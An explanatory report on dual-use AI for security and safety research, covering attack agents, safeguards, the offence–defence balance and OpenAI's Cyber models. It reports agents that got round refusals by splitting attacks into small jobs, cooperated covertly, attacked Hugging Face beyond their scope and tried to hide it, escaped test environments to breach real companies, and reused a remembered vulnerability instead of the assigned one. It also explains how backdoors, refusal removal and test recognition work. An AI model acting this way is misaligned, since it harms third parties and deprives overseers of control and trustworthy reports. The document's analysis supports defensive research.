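# Training AI systems for safety research and security work, and the risk that the skills are misused

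## What security and safety-research AI does, and why its skills can be misused

Security AI looks for flaws in software and helps to repair them. Safety-research AI studies how other AI models work, tests them for unwanted behaviour and helps to correct it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers, now train models for both jobs. Both jobs depend on knowing how systems fail. Someone who finds a flaw in a bank's software, for example, can report it to the bank or use it to steal money. Such knowledge is called dual use because it can be used for both protection and harm.

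### From language model to security agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in response to text. On its own, it answers a question and stops. An agent is a language model with a goal and tools, such as a command line or a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model reads the task, looks up what it needs, plans, picks an action, carries it out, reads the result and revises. The software around the model, which the survey calls the scaffold, holds the memory and controls when the loop ends. For example, an agent checking a program can read the code, guess at a weak point, test the guess by running the program on an unusual input, and try something else if nothing happens.

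Developers train a model further after its first large training run. Fine-tuning is more training on a narrower set of examples, such as flawed code paired with corrections. Reinforcement learning replaces the worked examples with a score. The model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. Security work suits this method unusually well because a computer can do much of the scoring, for example by checking whether a program crashed. Published security agents also concentrate on tasks with quick feedback. Shahriar and colleagues counted 52 papers on finding vulnerabilities and 50 on exploiting them, but only 2 on keeping access to a system after a break-in, a gap they attribute partly to ethical concerns.

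Developers then add two kinds of safeguard. A refusal is a model's trained habit of declining a request, and a blocking classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers and stops the ones it classifies as dangerous. More training can weaken refusals, and a classifier only works where the developer controls how the model runs. Neither safeguard can identify the user, so a request to find the flaw in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker.

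Models also refuse attack tasks less reliably when they work inside agents. Shahriar and colleagues review ARTEMIS, a system that sends several coordinated agents through a network. In a trial on a live network of about 8,000 machines, it outperformed nine of ten human professionals. The underlying models often refused attack tasks when asked directly, but completed them as part of the larger system. A plausible reason is that the software coordinating the agents splits an attack into small jobs, few of which look like an attack.

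### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A hypothetical example shows what these skills involve. A company runs a server that collects readings from weather stations. Each message begins with the number of characters that follow. The programmer reserved space for 100 characters and wrote the program to copy in however many that number specifies. The stations never send more than 60, so nothing goes wrong for years. But the program never checks whether the message will fit. If someone specifies 500 characters and sends 500, the program writes 400 of them past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever is stored in the adjacent memory.

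A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. It is called a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know about it.

An agent might find the flaw by reading the code, tracing the stated length from the line that receives it to the line that uses it and seeing no check in between. Or it might send the server thousands of malformed messages until one causes a crash, then work backwards from the crash to the flaw.

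The next step is a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real. Here, one message that states 500 and crashes the server every time would be enough. Maintainers have good reason to want one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of cURL, a data-transfer tool used in a great many connected devices, told KIOS in *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* that his team received 185 security reports in 2025, and fewer than 5% described a real security problem. He was convinced that AI had written the bogus ones. By early 2026, almost all of the bad reports had disappeared. About one in ten reports then described a genuine vulnerability, and most of the rest described ordinary bugs.

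An exploit goes further, making the server do what the sender wants. Somewhere past the end of that 100-character space, the computer may store a record of which instruction to run next. Meaningless surplus characters crash the server, but the sender can instead choose characters that overwrite this record with the right value. Modern operating systems shuffle the layout of memory to make this harder, and the attacker may need a second flaw to get around the shuffling. "Finding bugs is not making the bugs exploitable," Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Yahoo and Facebook, told KIOS. He added that the leading companies' models would not make bugs exploitable for a user, but he was referring to their guardrails, which are little evidence of what the models can do. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* relays Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Mythos Preview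 can find zero-days and turn them into fully working exploits.

The patch is a small change that discards any message whose stated length exceeds the available room. Most of the work comes before and after writing it. Stenberg says that agreeing whether a report describes a real problem takes his team most of the effort, and that once they agree it does, the fix takes little time. Somebody also has to check that the patch breaks nothing else, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program, and get every owner of such a server to install the new version. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed.

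Finding a flaw and building a proof of concept are the same work for attackers and defenders. Building the exploit is often shared too, since a defender may need one to learn how serious the flaw is, and the argument for teaching agents to attack starts from this need. The attacker then uses the exploit, spreads through the network and steals the data, while the defender writes a patch and waits for other people to install it.

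Delays in patching matter a great deal, because defenders may have to race attackers even after using AI to find a vulnerability first. *AISN #84*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that in October 2026 the maintainers of the programming language PHP announced an emergency update for two vulnerabilities. PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. Several security researchers, all using AI, had developed an exploit over the preceding months, and a team led by an OpenAI initiative prepared the fixes, which came out the day after the announcement. After the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws.

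### The same overlap in safety research

Suppose a model sometimes reports that it ran a test when it did not. A safety researcher, human or AI, would want to locate the source of this behavior, provoke it, and train it away. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can help locate the source. The researcher compares the model's internal activity during true and false reports, finds a pattern that differs, suppresses it, and checks whether the false reports stop. To provoke the behavior, the researcher writes situations that encourage false reports, such as a deadline or a broken testing tool, and counts how often the model makes them. To train it away, the researcher uses examples of honest reports or penalizes false ones.

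The same skills can be used against a model's refusals. Someone who locates the internal pattern behind a refusal knows what to switch off. Someone practised at provoking bad behaviour in tests can look for wording that gets a model to write malicious code. And the training that removes a bad habit can instil it instead if someone swaps the good examples for the bad ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this last possibility tampering. A tamperer could plant a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model behave in a particular way under certain conditions, or a hidden objective that guides what the model does. Researchers have already trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. It is unclear whether anyone could tamper with a serious system in practice, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers expect ordinary security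 measures to prevent it.

These skills require different levels of access. Anyone who can send a model messages can try to provoke it. Locating and retraining generally require the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. An outsider would have to steal the weights unless the developer has published them.

Results in safety research are also harder to confirm than the fix to the weather server. If the patched server withstands the 500-character message, that particular flaw is fixed. A model that passes every honesty test may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. An AI system that designs honesty tests would presumably also learn a good deal about what testers look for.

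### Three routes to harm

In the most familiar case, a user misuses the system. Bengio and colleagues cite a November 2025 case in which an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Taiwanese researchers cited in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #80* say that state-sponsored Chinese hackers mostly use the Chinese model DeepSeek because it is cheap to run and refuses less, but that some groups have also succeeded with Claude Code and ChatGPT.

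Misuse can also occur when the system or its weights reach people the developer never meant to serve. A thief may copy the weights, or the developer may release them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Some further training can then remove the model's refusals, and no classifier blocks misuse unless whoever has the weights installs one. RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites competing systems from OpenAI and China's 360 Digital Security Group, and expects the capability to spread whatever happens to any single model.

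In the remaining route to misuse, the system itself acts beyond its instructions, without any malicious person involved. Human security testers work within a scope, which sets out the systems they may touch and the actions they may take. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been cooperating covertly beforehand. A United Nations panel of 40 experts later examined the attack and found that the agents had identified their actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, but went ahead and tried to hide them, according to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026).

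A limit that works on one of these routes may do nothing on another, so it helps to consider them separately. For example, checking customers' identities can stop a criminal from signing up, but not a thief who has a copy of the weights or an agent that leaves its scope during the developer's own tests. The routes can also overlap, since someone who steals a model becomes a user whom nobody checks.

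### The offence–defence balance

Attackers and defenders can use the same skill, so its effect on security depends on which side gains more from it. Researchers call this the offence–defence balance. Bengio and colleagues write that AI has made it uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit more, and that the outcome depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. They point out, for example, that no standard method exists for showing that an AI security tool is reliable, so a hospital or power company hesitates to adopt one, while a criminal can use whatever works often enough. They add that governments face a dilemma, because safeguards that block every security request also hamper defenders.

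Bengio and colleagues based this view on existing research, which a team of more than 30 writers reviewed. Outside specialists, industry, civil society and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts. The evidence about capability comes largely from tests and competitions. In one competition, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. The evidence about actual attacks comes mostly from incident reports and from security firms and AI developers. Bengio and colleagues' agnosticism is fair because, as they acknowledge, these sources rarely show whether AI caused an increase in attacks.

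When the report appeared in February 2026, it stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. By October, however, the Center for AI Safety was citing a Reuters report of a criminal whose agents had autonomously broken into more than 100 companies. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can beat any hardened organisation or escape a capable security team. The NCSC also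 received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of that rise may be because victims have become quicker to suspect AI.

The Center for AI Safety argues in AISN #80 that the balance currently favours attackers because networks contain countless vulnerabilities. This seems right in the short run, since an attacker needs only one unpatched server, while the defender has to patch them all. The argument weakens over a longer period, because software contains a limited number of such vulnerabilities and a defender who finds them before release leaves fewer for others to find. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* adds that defenders can use AI to detect and respond to attacks as well as to harden their systems.

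Shahriar and colleagues classified 60 of 113 systems that use agents for security work (53.1%) as having directly offensive or broadly dual-use capabilities. They searched four large research collections for papers on agents and security published between January 2023 and May 2026, then added others by hand and by following references. This gave 274 papers, of which 113 were about using agents for security work. One author classified the papers in each part of the survey, a second checked the labels, and a third settled disagreements.

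The number counts research papers, so it measures what researchers publish, not how often anyone misuses the results. It also combines tools for breaking in with tools that could merely help someone break in. The survey gives decision rules for its least obvious classifications, but not for dual use, so a stricter reader might get 40 and a looser one 80. Still, the category includes some striking tools, such as MalGEN, which its makers present as a platform for defensive research. MalGEN writes malicious programs, and about half of its samples got past every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products at once.

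A less quoted comparison in the same survey may be a better guide to the balance between offense and defense. Of 47 purely offensive systems, 39 could plan and carry out a whole task with little or no human approval, compared with 5 of 35 purely defensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the gap to caution more than to ability: a defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers does damage itself, so developers keep a human in the loop, which takes time.

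## The argument for teaching AI agents to attack so that defenders gain

Security teams have long paid people to attack them. A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems with permission and reports how, so that the client can close the gap. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, want AI developers to build agents that do the same. The four computer scientists, who work in Australia, the United States and Singapore, wrote a position paper, so they argue for a course of action and report no experiment of their own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

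1. A shortage of skilled people has limited attacks. A sophisticated exploit takes expertise and often months of work, so attackers either pick a few valuable targets or send the same generic attack to everyone.
2. AI agents remove this limit. They can probe thousands of systems at almost no extra cost per target, so attackers can profit even from a low success rate.
3. The safeguards that developers put on models do not stop attackers who run open-weight models, get around the safeguards, or build their own systems.
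4. Attacks by AI agents are therefore inevitable.
5. To prepare, defenders need to predict how these attacks will unfold, and only agents that can attack will let them do so at the necessary scale.
6. Defenders can contain such agents and turn what they find into defensive tools that are safe to release.
7. Defenders should therefore teach AI agents to hack, in controlled settings, before their adversaries master the skill.

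They have in mind a skilled criminal who wants money and is short of staff. This criminal doesn't need to break into any particular company. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt by an AI agent costs $1 and one attempt in 1,000 brings in $5,000. The criminal spends $1,000 per success and keeps $4,000, even though the agent fails 99.9% of the time.

### The proposed programme

Zhuo and colleagues first want better measurements of attack skill. The benchmarks they reviewed left out whole stages of an attack, such as chaining several exploits. The best agent they list scored 28.9% on CyberGym, where an agent is given an entire software project and must produce a proof of concept without any hint of where the flaw is. Scores like this go out of date quickly. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites an attack tool, cochise, whose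 success rate reportedly rose 16- to 25-fold with models released from about November 2025.

Zhuo and colleagues also want developers to train agents specifically for attack. Most attack agents at the time followed a sequence of steps that a human expert had written, and they learned nothing from one job to the next. Zhuo and colleagues would instead train agents with reinforcement learning in cyber ranges, replicas of real networks built for practice. The range can score every attempt automatically, and the agent may discover methods that no human has written down.

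The next step is containment, in which developers would test each version of an agent and assign it to a tier that determines where it may run. The agent would attack only inside audited ranges with no route to the public internet, and tamper-evident logs would record everything it did. Developers would use those logs to produce patches and tests, and to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws. They would deploy only these defensive agents outside the ranges.

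### Whether attackers will get there anyway

Attackers have certainly begun to use agents. Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that attackers mostly used language models to speed up familiar work. But they also describe JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

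Joshua Saxe doubts that attackers' lack of skill was protecting anyone. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* identifies him as a former AI security lead at Meta who has since co-founded a security company. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he recalls that the penetration testers his employers used reached their objectives alarmingly often. He reasons that if attackers had lacked only new vulnerabilities, AI should already have produced a surge of breaches, and he saw none. His experience is a good reason to doubt that large companies were safe before AI. It is weaker evidence about the small, poorly maintained systems that Zhuo and colleagues worry about, which skilled attackers used to ignore because they weren't worth the effort. His argument from the absence of a surge is also less convincing now that a criminal's agents have reportedly broken into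 more than 100 companies.

However, the economics may be less favourable to attackers than the paper suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that attackers usually need several actions to complete an attack, and defenders have a chance to notice each one. An agent that makes thousands of clumsy attempts is easy to notice, even though it is cheap to run.

Zhuo and colleagues have a stronger case on safeguards. They go through five kinds:

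- Developers can filter attack material out of the training data, but a model that reasons well about code can work out attacks it has never read about.
- They can train refusals, but attackers can reword a request, split it up, or retrain the model.
- They can alter the internal activity behind a behaviour, but such edits often stop working in unfamiliar situations.
- They can screen requests and answers, but a classifier that judges them one at a time misses harm spread over many.
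- They can restrict who uses a model, but this does nothing once someone leaks it, copies it or builds an equivalent.

People who build attack agents already get past some of these safeguards. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reports that 17% of the published prototypes it audited bypassed a model's safety controls, and a further 6% used models chosen for their weaker safeguards. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes agencies (United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody can now keep these capabilities from malicious users.

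A safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful if it delays attackers. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, thinks that having models report malicious prompts to the authorities would give defenders "a few months at best". Even that delay would be valuable to a defender who needs three months to repair something.

AI models may also gain attack skill without anyone teaching it. Happe and colleagues write that Claude Mythos Preview has advanced offensive abilities even though Anthropic did not specifically train it for cybersecurity. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model still scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new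 Kimi model*. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. If they are roughly right, general coding skill accounts for most of the performance. That would support the claim that attackers will get capable agents anyway, but weaken the claim that defenders must train agents specially to keep up.

### From attack skill to defence

Zhuo and colleagues argue that existing vulnerability detection tools find flaws but don't predict how attackers would use them. Defenders need that prediction because they cannot fix everything. Saxe writes that security staff are so busy that they deal only with the most obvious risks, and are tired of alerts that don't confirm an exposure. An agent that can build a working exploit could show them which 10 of 1,000 warnings to deal with first.

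Human education also offers a precedent. Happe and colleagues review two studies of whether universities should teach students to hack. Both concluded that competent defenders need to learn attack techniques, and both recommended safeguards such as codes of conduct and supervision. The comparison with AI is limited, because students also spend years among professionals who care how people use the skill, and because some AI models can be downloaded after training.

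Zhuo and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect that an agent trained to attack would predict real attacks better than one trained only to find flaws, but they don't compare the two. It would help to know whether the attack-trained agent does predict better, and by how much.

Even a good prediction helps only if somebody acts on it. In the DARPA contest, the system that found 77% of the planted vulnerabilities patched 61%, and it did not have to persuade a maintainer to accept a patch or wait for a hospital to install one. The maintainers of cURL now spend hours a day on good bug reports, according to Happe and colleagues. For attacks that hide a new vulnerability inside a proposed fix, Happe and colleagues cite research that puts the attacker's costs at about a thousandth of the defender's.

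Researchers have not settled whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, from Georgetown University, considers how AI would affect nine published arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and finds no single answer. In a 2025 report for CNAS, an American think tank, Caleb Withers finds that AI has historically helped defenders but that more autonomous systems could tip the balance towards attackers.

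### A race to patch one flaw

A small calculation shows why repair matters so much. It is the present author's own simplification and does not come from Zhuo and colleagues.

Take one flaw that nobody has found yet. Defenders find it at rate d and attackers at rate a, both per year. A rate of 3 means an average wait of four months. Discovery is random, so a side that has searched for a year without success is no closer than when it started. Once defenders find the flaw, they need time T to patch it. The chance that the patch comes before the attackers' discovery is

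P = d/(d + a) × e^(−aT)

The first part, d/(d + a), is the chance that defenders find the flaw first. The second is the chance that attackers then fail to find it while defenders work on the patch. With d = 3, a = 1 and T = 0.25 (three months), these are 75% and about 78%, and their product is about 58%.

| Who gets four times faster | d | a | T in years | Chance that the patch comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
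| Nobody | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Attackers' search only | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Both sides' search | 12 | 4 | 0.25 | 28% |
| Defenders' search only | 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Both sides' search, and patching | 12 | 4 | 0.0625 | 58% |

When both sides search four times faster, defenders still find the flaw first 75% of the time, but they win less often because attackers are much more likely to find it during the same three months of repair. Defenders cannot make up for this by searching harder, because with a = 4 and T = 0.25, they would win only 37% of the time even if they found every flaw instantly.

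The argument for attack training is most vulnerable in its assumption that attackers will speed up whatever defenders do. If they will, the chance in the table is 16% if defenders don't speed up and 28% if they do, so Zhuo and colleagues are right that defenders should speed up too. But if attackers speed up only because defenders built the skill and it leaked, the training has reduced the chance from 58% to 28%. Defenders could hope for 72% if they kept the skill to themselves for a while.

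The model leaves out a lot. It treats the two searches as independent, although two agents built on similar AI models may well notice the same flaw in the same week. It understates defenders' chances by leaving out the time attackers need to build an exploit, and overstates them by stopping when the patch is ready, since attackers can study a published patch and many owners install it late. It also covers only one flaw. If a system had ten independent flaws and defenders had a 58% chance of patching each in time, they would patch all ten in time in about 0.5% of cases, although an attacker who finds one of the flaws may still trip an alarm.

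Attack skill could shorten part of T, since a proof of concept helps settle whether a vulnerability report is genuine. The record of Claude Mythos can help show how quickly maintainers repair what AI finds, though owners still have to install the repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds the condition that companies must invest in defence, which many will not do. It cites earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe on what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more.

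### Keeping the skill contained

The most serious objection is that a capability, once built, can leak or be copied. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, warned that openly releasing models with strong hacking skills could give those skills directly to bad actors, according to Fortune's *Anthropic Mythos cybersecurity capabilities highlight problem of AI's concentration of power* (2026). Researchers often release attack tools. *Recognition Without Mitigation* found that the makers of at least 21 of the prototypes it audited (39%) had published the source code.

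Zhuo and colleagues make a version of this objection themselves when they dismiss access controls, partly because models behind such controls can leak or get copied. The same is true of an attack agent in a cyber range. They could fairly reply that a model with no outside users has fewer ways to leak than one with millions of customers, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that keeping the skill in the hands of responsible researchers is a significant challenge, and they suggest access control as the remedy.

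The agent may also escape on its own. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in a test called ExploitGym, which asks agents to turn 898 real vulnerabilities into working attacks. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies because a testing partner had accidentally left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed.

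These failures show that well-funded developers can get the isolation wrong. They don't refute the proposal, because Zhuo and colleagues asked for strict isolation and the developers did not maintain it. Three cases in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but reinforcement learning can require many runs, and the same mistake could happen in any of them.

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and several hundred other researchers called on developers to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet by default. They also want companies to report containment failures to a new international body, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. The signatories do not ask developers to stop training such models. Their main demand is close to what Zhuo and colleagues proposed in February.

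### Whether an agent can be purely defensive

Bruce Schneier, an American security specialist, thinks it is impossible to build a model that can repair software but not attack it. He argues that doctors cannot learn to treat poisoning without learning how poisons work, and that a model that can find and fix vulnerabilities likewise has the knowledge to exploit them. If he is right, the "defensive-only" agents that Zhuo and colleagues want to release would still pose much of the danger outside the range.

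Proponents' best answer to the risk of misuse is that a developer can restrict what an agent does without restricting what it knows. A repair agent that can edit code but cannot send traffic to other machines would be hard to use for a break-in. This safeguard works only while the developer runs the agent. Anyone who obtains the weights can attach whatever tools they like and use the agent's skill at diagnosing flaws to attack systems where those flaws haven't been fixed.

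Releasing only patches and tests, and keeping both agents private, would be safer, but the patches and tests would still reveal information that attackers could use. For example, the natural test for the patched weather-station server is a 500-character message that also serves as a proof of concept against every unpatched server.

### The case for delay and the case for wide access

Happe and colleagues come closest to arguing for delay. They expect attackers to gain more in the short term, and they raise the idea of proportionate restrictions on dangerous models and tools until defenders are better prepared or reliable controls exist. These restrictions concern access, so a developer could accept the argument and continue training. Part of their reasoning is that the usual disclosure practice in security research doesn't work for agents. A researcher who writes an exploit for one product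 can wait for the manufacturer to patch it before publishing, but there is no particular manufacturer to warn about a general attack agent.

*On excluding dangerous information from training* goes further and proposes leaving cybersecurity knowledge out of the most capable general models altogether, while letting penetration testers train narrow models for their own use. One reader replied that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code, and that hurried users would deploy it anyway. That seems a real drawback, given how much software AI now writes.

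Saxe would open the strongest models to as many defenders as possible, including students and volunteers, because making a model reliable at defensive work will take a great deal of experimentation. He points to Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits, and to fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input. Both alarmed people when they were new, but he believes both ended up helping defenders more than attackers. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since Metasploit needed a person to choose the target and run the attack, which an AI agent might do itself. Saxe says he would support restricting access to a model if the evidence changed.

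The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack is his side's best example. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* reports that when the company's staff tried to analyse the intrusion, restrictions on Anthropic's model blocked the work, so they ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. Running it there also kept stolen passwords in the logs from going to an outside company. The episode is a reason not to block defenders in an emergency, but it does not show that everyone should have the model, because checking who is asking might also solve the problem.

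Making these agents widely available doesn't guarantee that everyone is protected either. *The dual use gap* asks who the "us" is when people say that good AI will defend us, since a school or a small company may have nobody to run the agent or act on its findings. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warned in an open letter of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026). They wanted AI developers to give their best models to hospitals and infrastructure providers, and governments to help fund the defence (The Irish Times, *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing*, 2026). Several of them sell these models, but their request for public money addresses a problem that attack training doesn't, because a hospital that knows all its vulnerabilities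 still needs someone to fix them.

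## OpenAI's Cyber models: what specialised training adds

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI released four models with extra training for security work: GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. It built each from one of its general models. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber from GPT-6 Astra. They resemble the attack-trained agents that Zhuo and colleagues proposed keeping inside closed practice networks, but OpenAI lets approved customers use its models.

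Extra training can make a model more willing to help with security requests, more skilled at them, or both. If a Cyber model is only more willing, the general model already has the same skill, and an attacker who gets past its refusals has little to gain from the Cyber model. If the training also adds skill, keeping the Cyber model away from attackers denies them skill they couldn't get from the general model.

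### Four models in seven months

GPT-5.4-Cyber came out in April, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* calls it "cyber-permissive", meaning it refuses fewer security requests than a general model. According to TechRadar's *'Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense'*, it also gained the ability to reverse engineer software, or work out what a program does without its source code. Defenders use this technique on malicious software, but attackers also use it on commercial products.

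OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, and the full version on 22 June. In *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI says it designed the preview mainly to reduce unnecessary refusals, and that the June version was also more capable. The announcement compares the June version with the general GPT-5.5 rather than with the preview, so it doesn't separate the effect of fewer refusals from the effect of greater capability.

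OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, released on 10 August, to find zero-days, combine several exploits into a longer attack, and refuse less. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November for selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access programme for advanced security work. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model was also trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

### How much more willing the Cyber models are

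Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models by the summer. Penetration testers need help with the requests that models have learned to decline.

To measure the change, OpenAI wrote an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The company sends a model requests about advanced tasks, such as getting past a login or gaining more control over a machine than an account should have, and counts how often the model responds. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

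| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual system-level blocks | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without those blocks | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The small gap between the first two rows shows that removing the system-level blocks, such as classifiers, made almost no difference here. Nearly all of these refusals came from Sol's own training, so OpenAI had to train the model again to get rid of them.

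OpenAI filled the test with high-risk requests it expected a general model to refuse, so the 1.5% doesn't mean that Sol is useless for security. OpenAI recommends Sol without the blocks for most defensive work, including code review and analysing malicious software.

The test also doesn't measure judgement, since a model that helped everyone with everything would score 100%. One example OpenAI published is a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's protections and reads a browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. An authorised tester might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief would ask for it in the same words. When a model refuses so few requests, nearly all protection against misuse has to come from checking who the customer is and watching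 what they do.

The clearest sign of GPT-6 Cyber's willingness to take on security tasks comes from a test called RemoteExploitBench. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused all of them, even with the relaxed safeguards that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. Because Astra attempted none of the tasks, the 95-point gap does not show how much the two models differ in ability.

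NewsBricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* gives further rates for GPT-6 Cyber: 100% of general safety and patching requests, 96% of requests to build exploits and 97% of authorised attack exercises. These figures deserve some caution, because the article wrongly says that all the Linux flaws the model reproduced were already known. The categories also differ from those in the August test, so the 96% is not directly comparable with that test's 95.0%.

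### What the skill tests involve

OpenAI mostly measures skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created the benchmark ExploitGym with OpenAI and other AI developers. It gives an agent a known vulnerability, which the agent has to turn into an exploit that runs code of the agent's choosing on the target. In the earlier weather server example, a message that only crashed the server would receive no credit.

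ExploitBench is harder. Its tasks all concern V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent again starts from a vulnerability and must develop it into a full exploit, but it gets less information about the flaw, and more of V8's defences stay on. The standard setting allows 300 turns, in each of which the agent acts and reads the result.

OpenAI has also used CyberGym, one of the benchmarks that Zhuo and colleagues reviewed, and SEC-bench Pro, where an agent searches complicated software for vulnerabilities and writes proofs of concept. In November the company added a test in which the model tries to break into web applications, scored by recall, the share of the applications' flaws that the model finds.

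Comparing each Cyber model with the general model behind it is the fairest way to see what specialised training adds. The June figures below come from OpenAI, Astra's November score on ExploitGym from ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber*, and the web results from ETV Bharat.

| Test | General model | Cyber model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, June | GPT-5.5: 81.8% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | 3.8 |
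| SEC-bench Pro, June | GPT-5.5: 63.1% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 69.8% | 6.7 |
| ExploitGym, June | GPT-5.5: 25.95% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5% | 13.55 |
| ExploitGym, November | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | 6.1 |
| Web applications, November | GPT-6 Astra: 32% | GPT-6 Cyber: 40.3% | 8.3 |

Specialised training seems to help, and in June it helped most with building exploits, the part of the work attackers need most. But most of each score comes from the general model. In November, Astra reached 42.4% on ExploitGym without the specialised training, and GPT-6 Cyber scored about six points higher.

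Even those six points may not all come from added skill, since a general model fails any task it refuses. However, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most security tasks even where Astra made an attempt, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The training therefore appears to add some skill, but showing how much would require a score for each test that excludes refusals.

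A model can also score higher by remembering published vulnerabilities. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then remembered a different published one and used it to get in. OpenAI responded by building a benchmark from vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on it, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

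### Why the June and November scores don't line up

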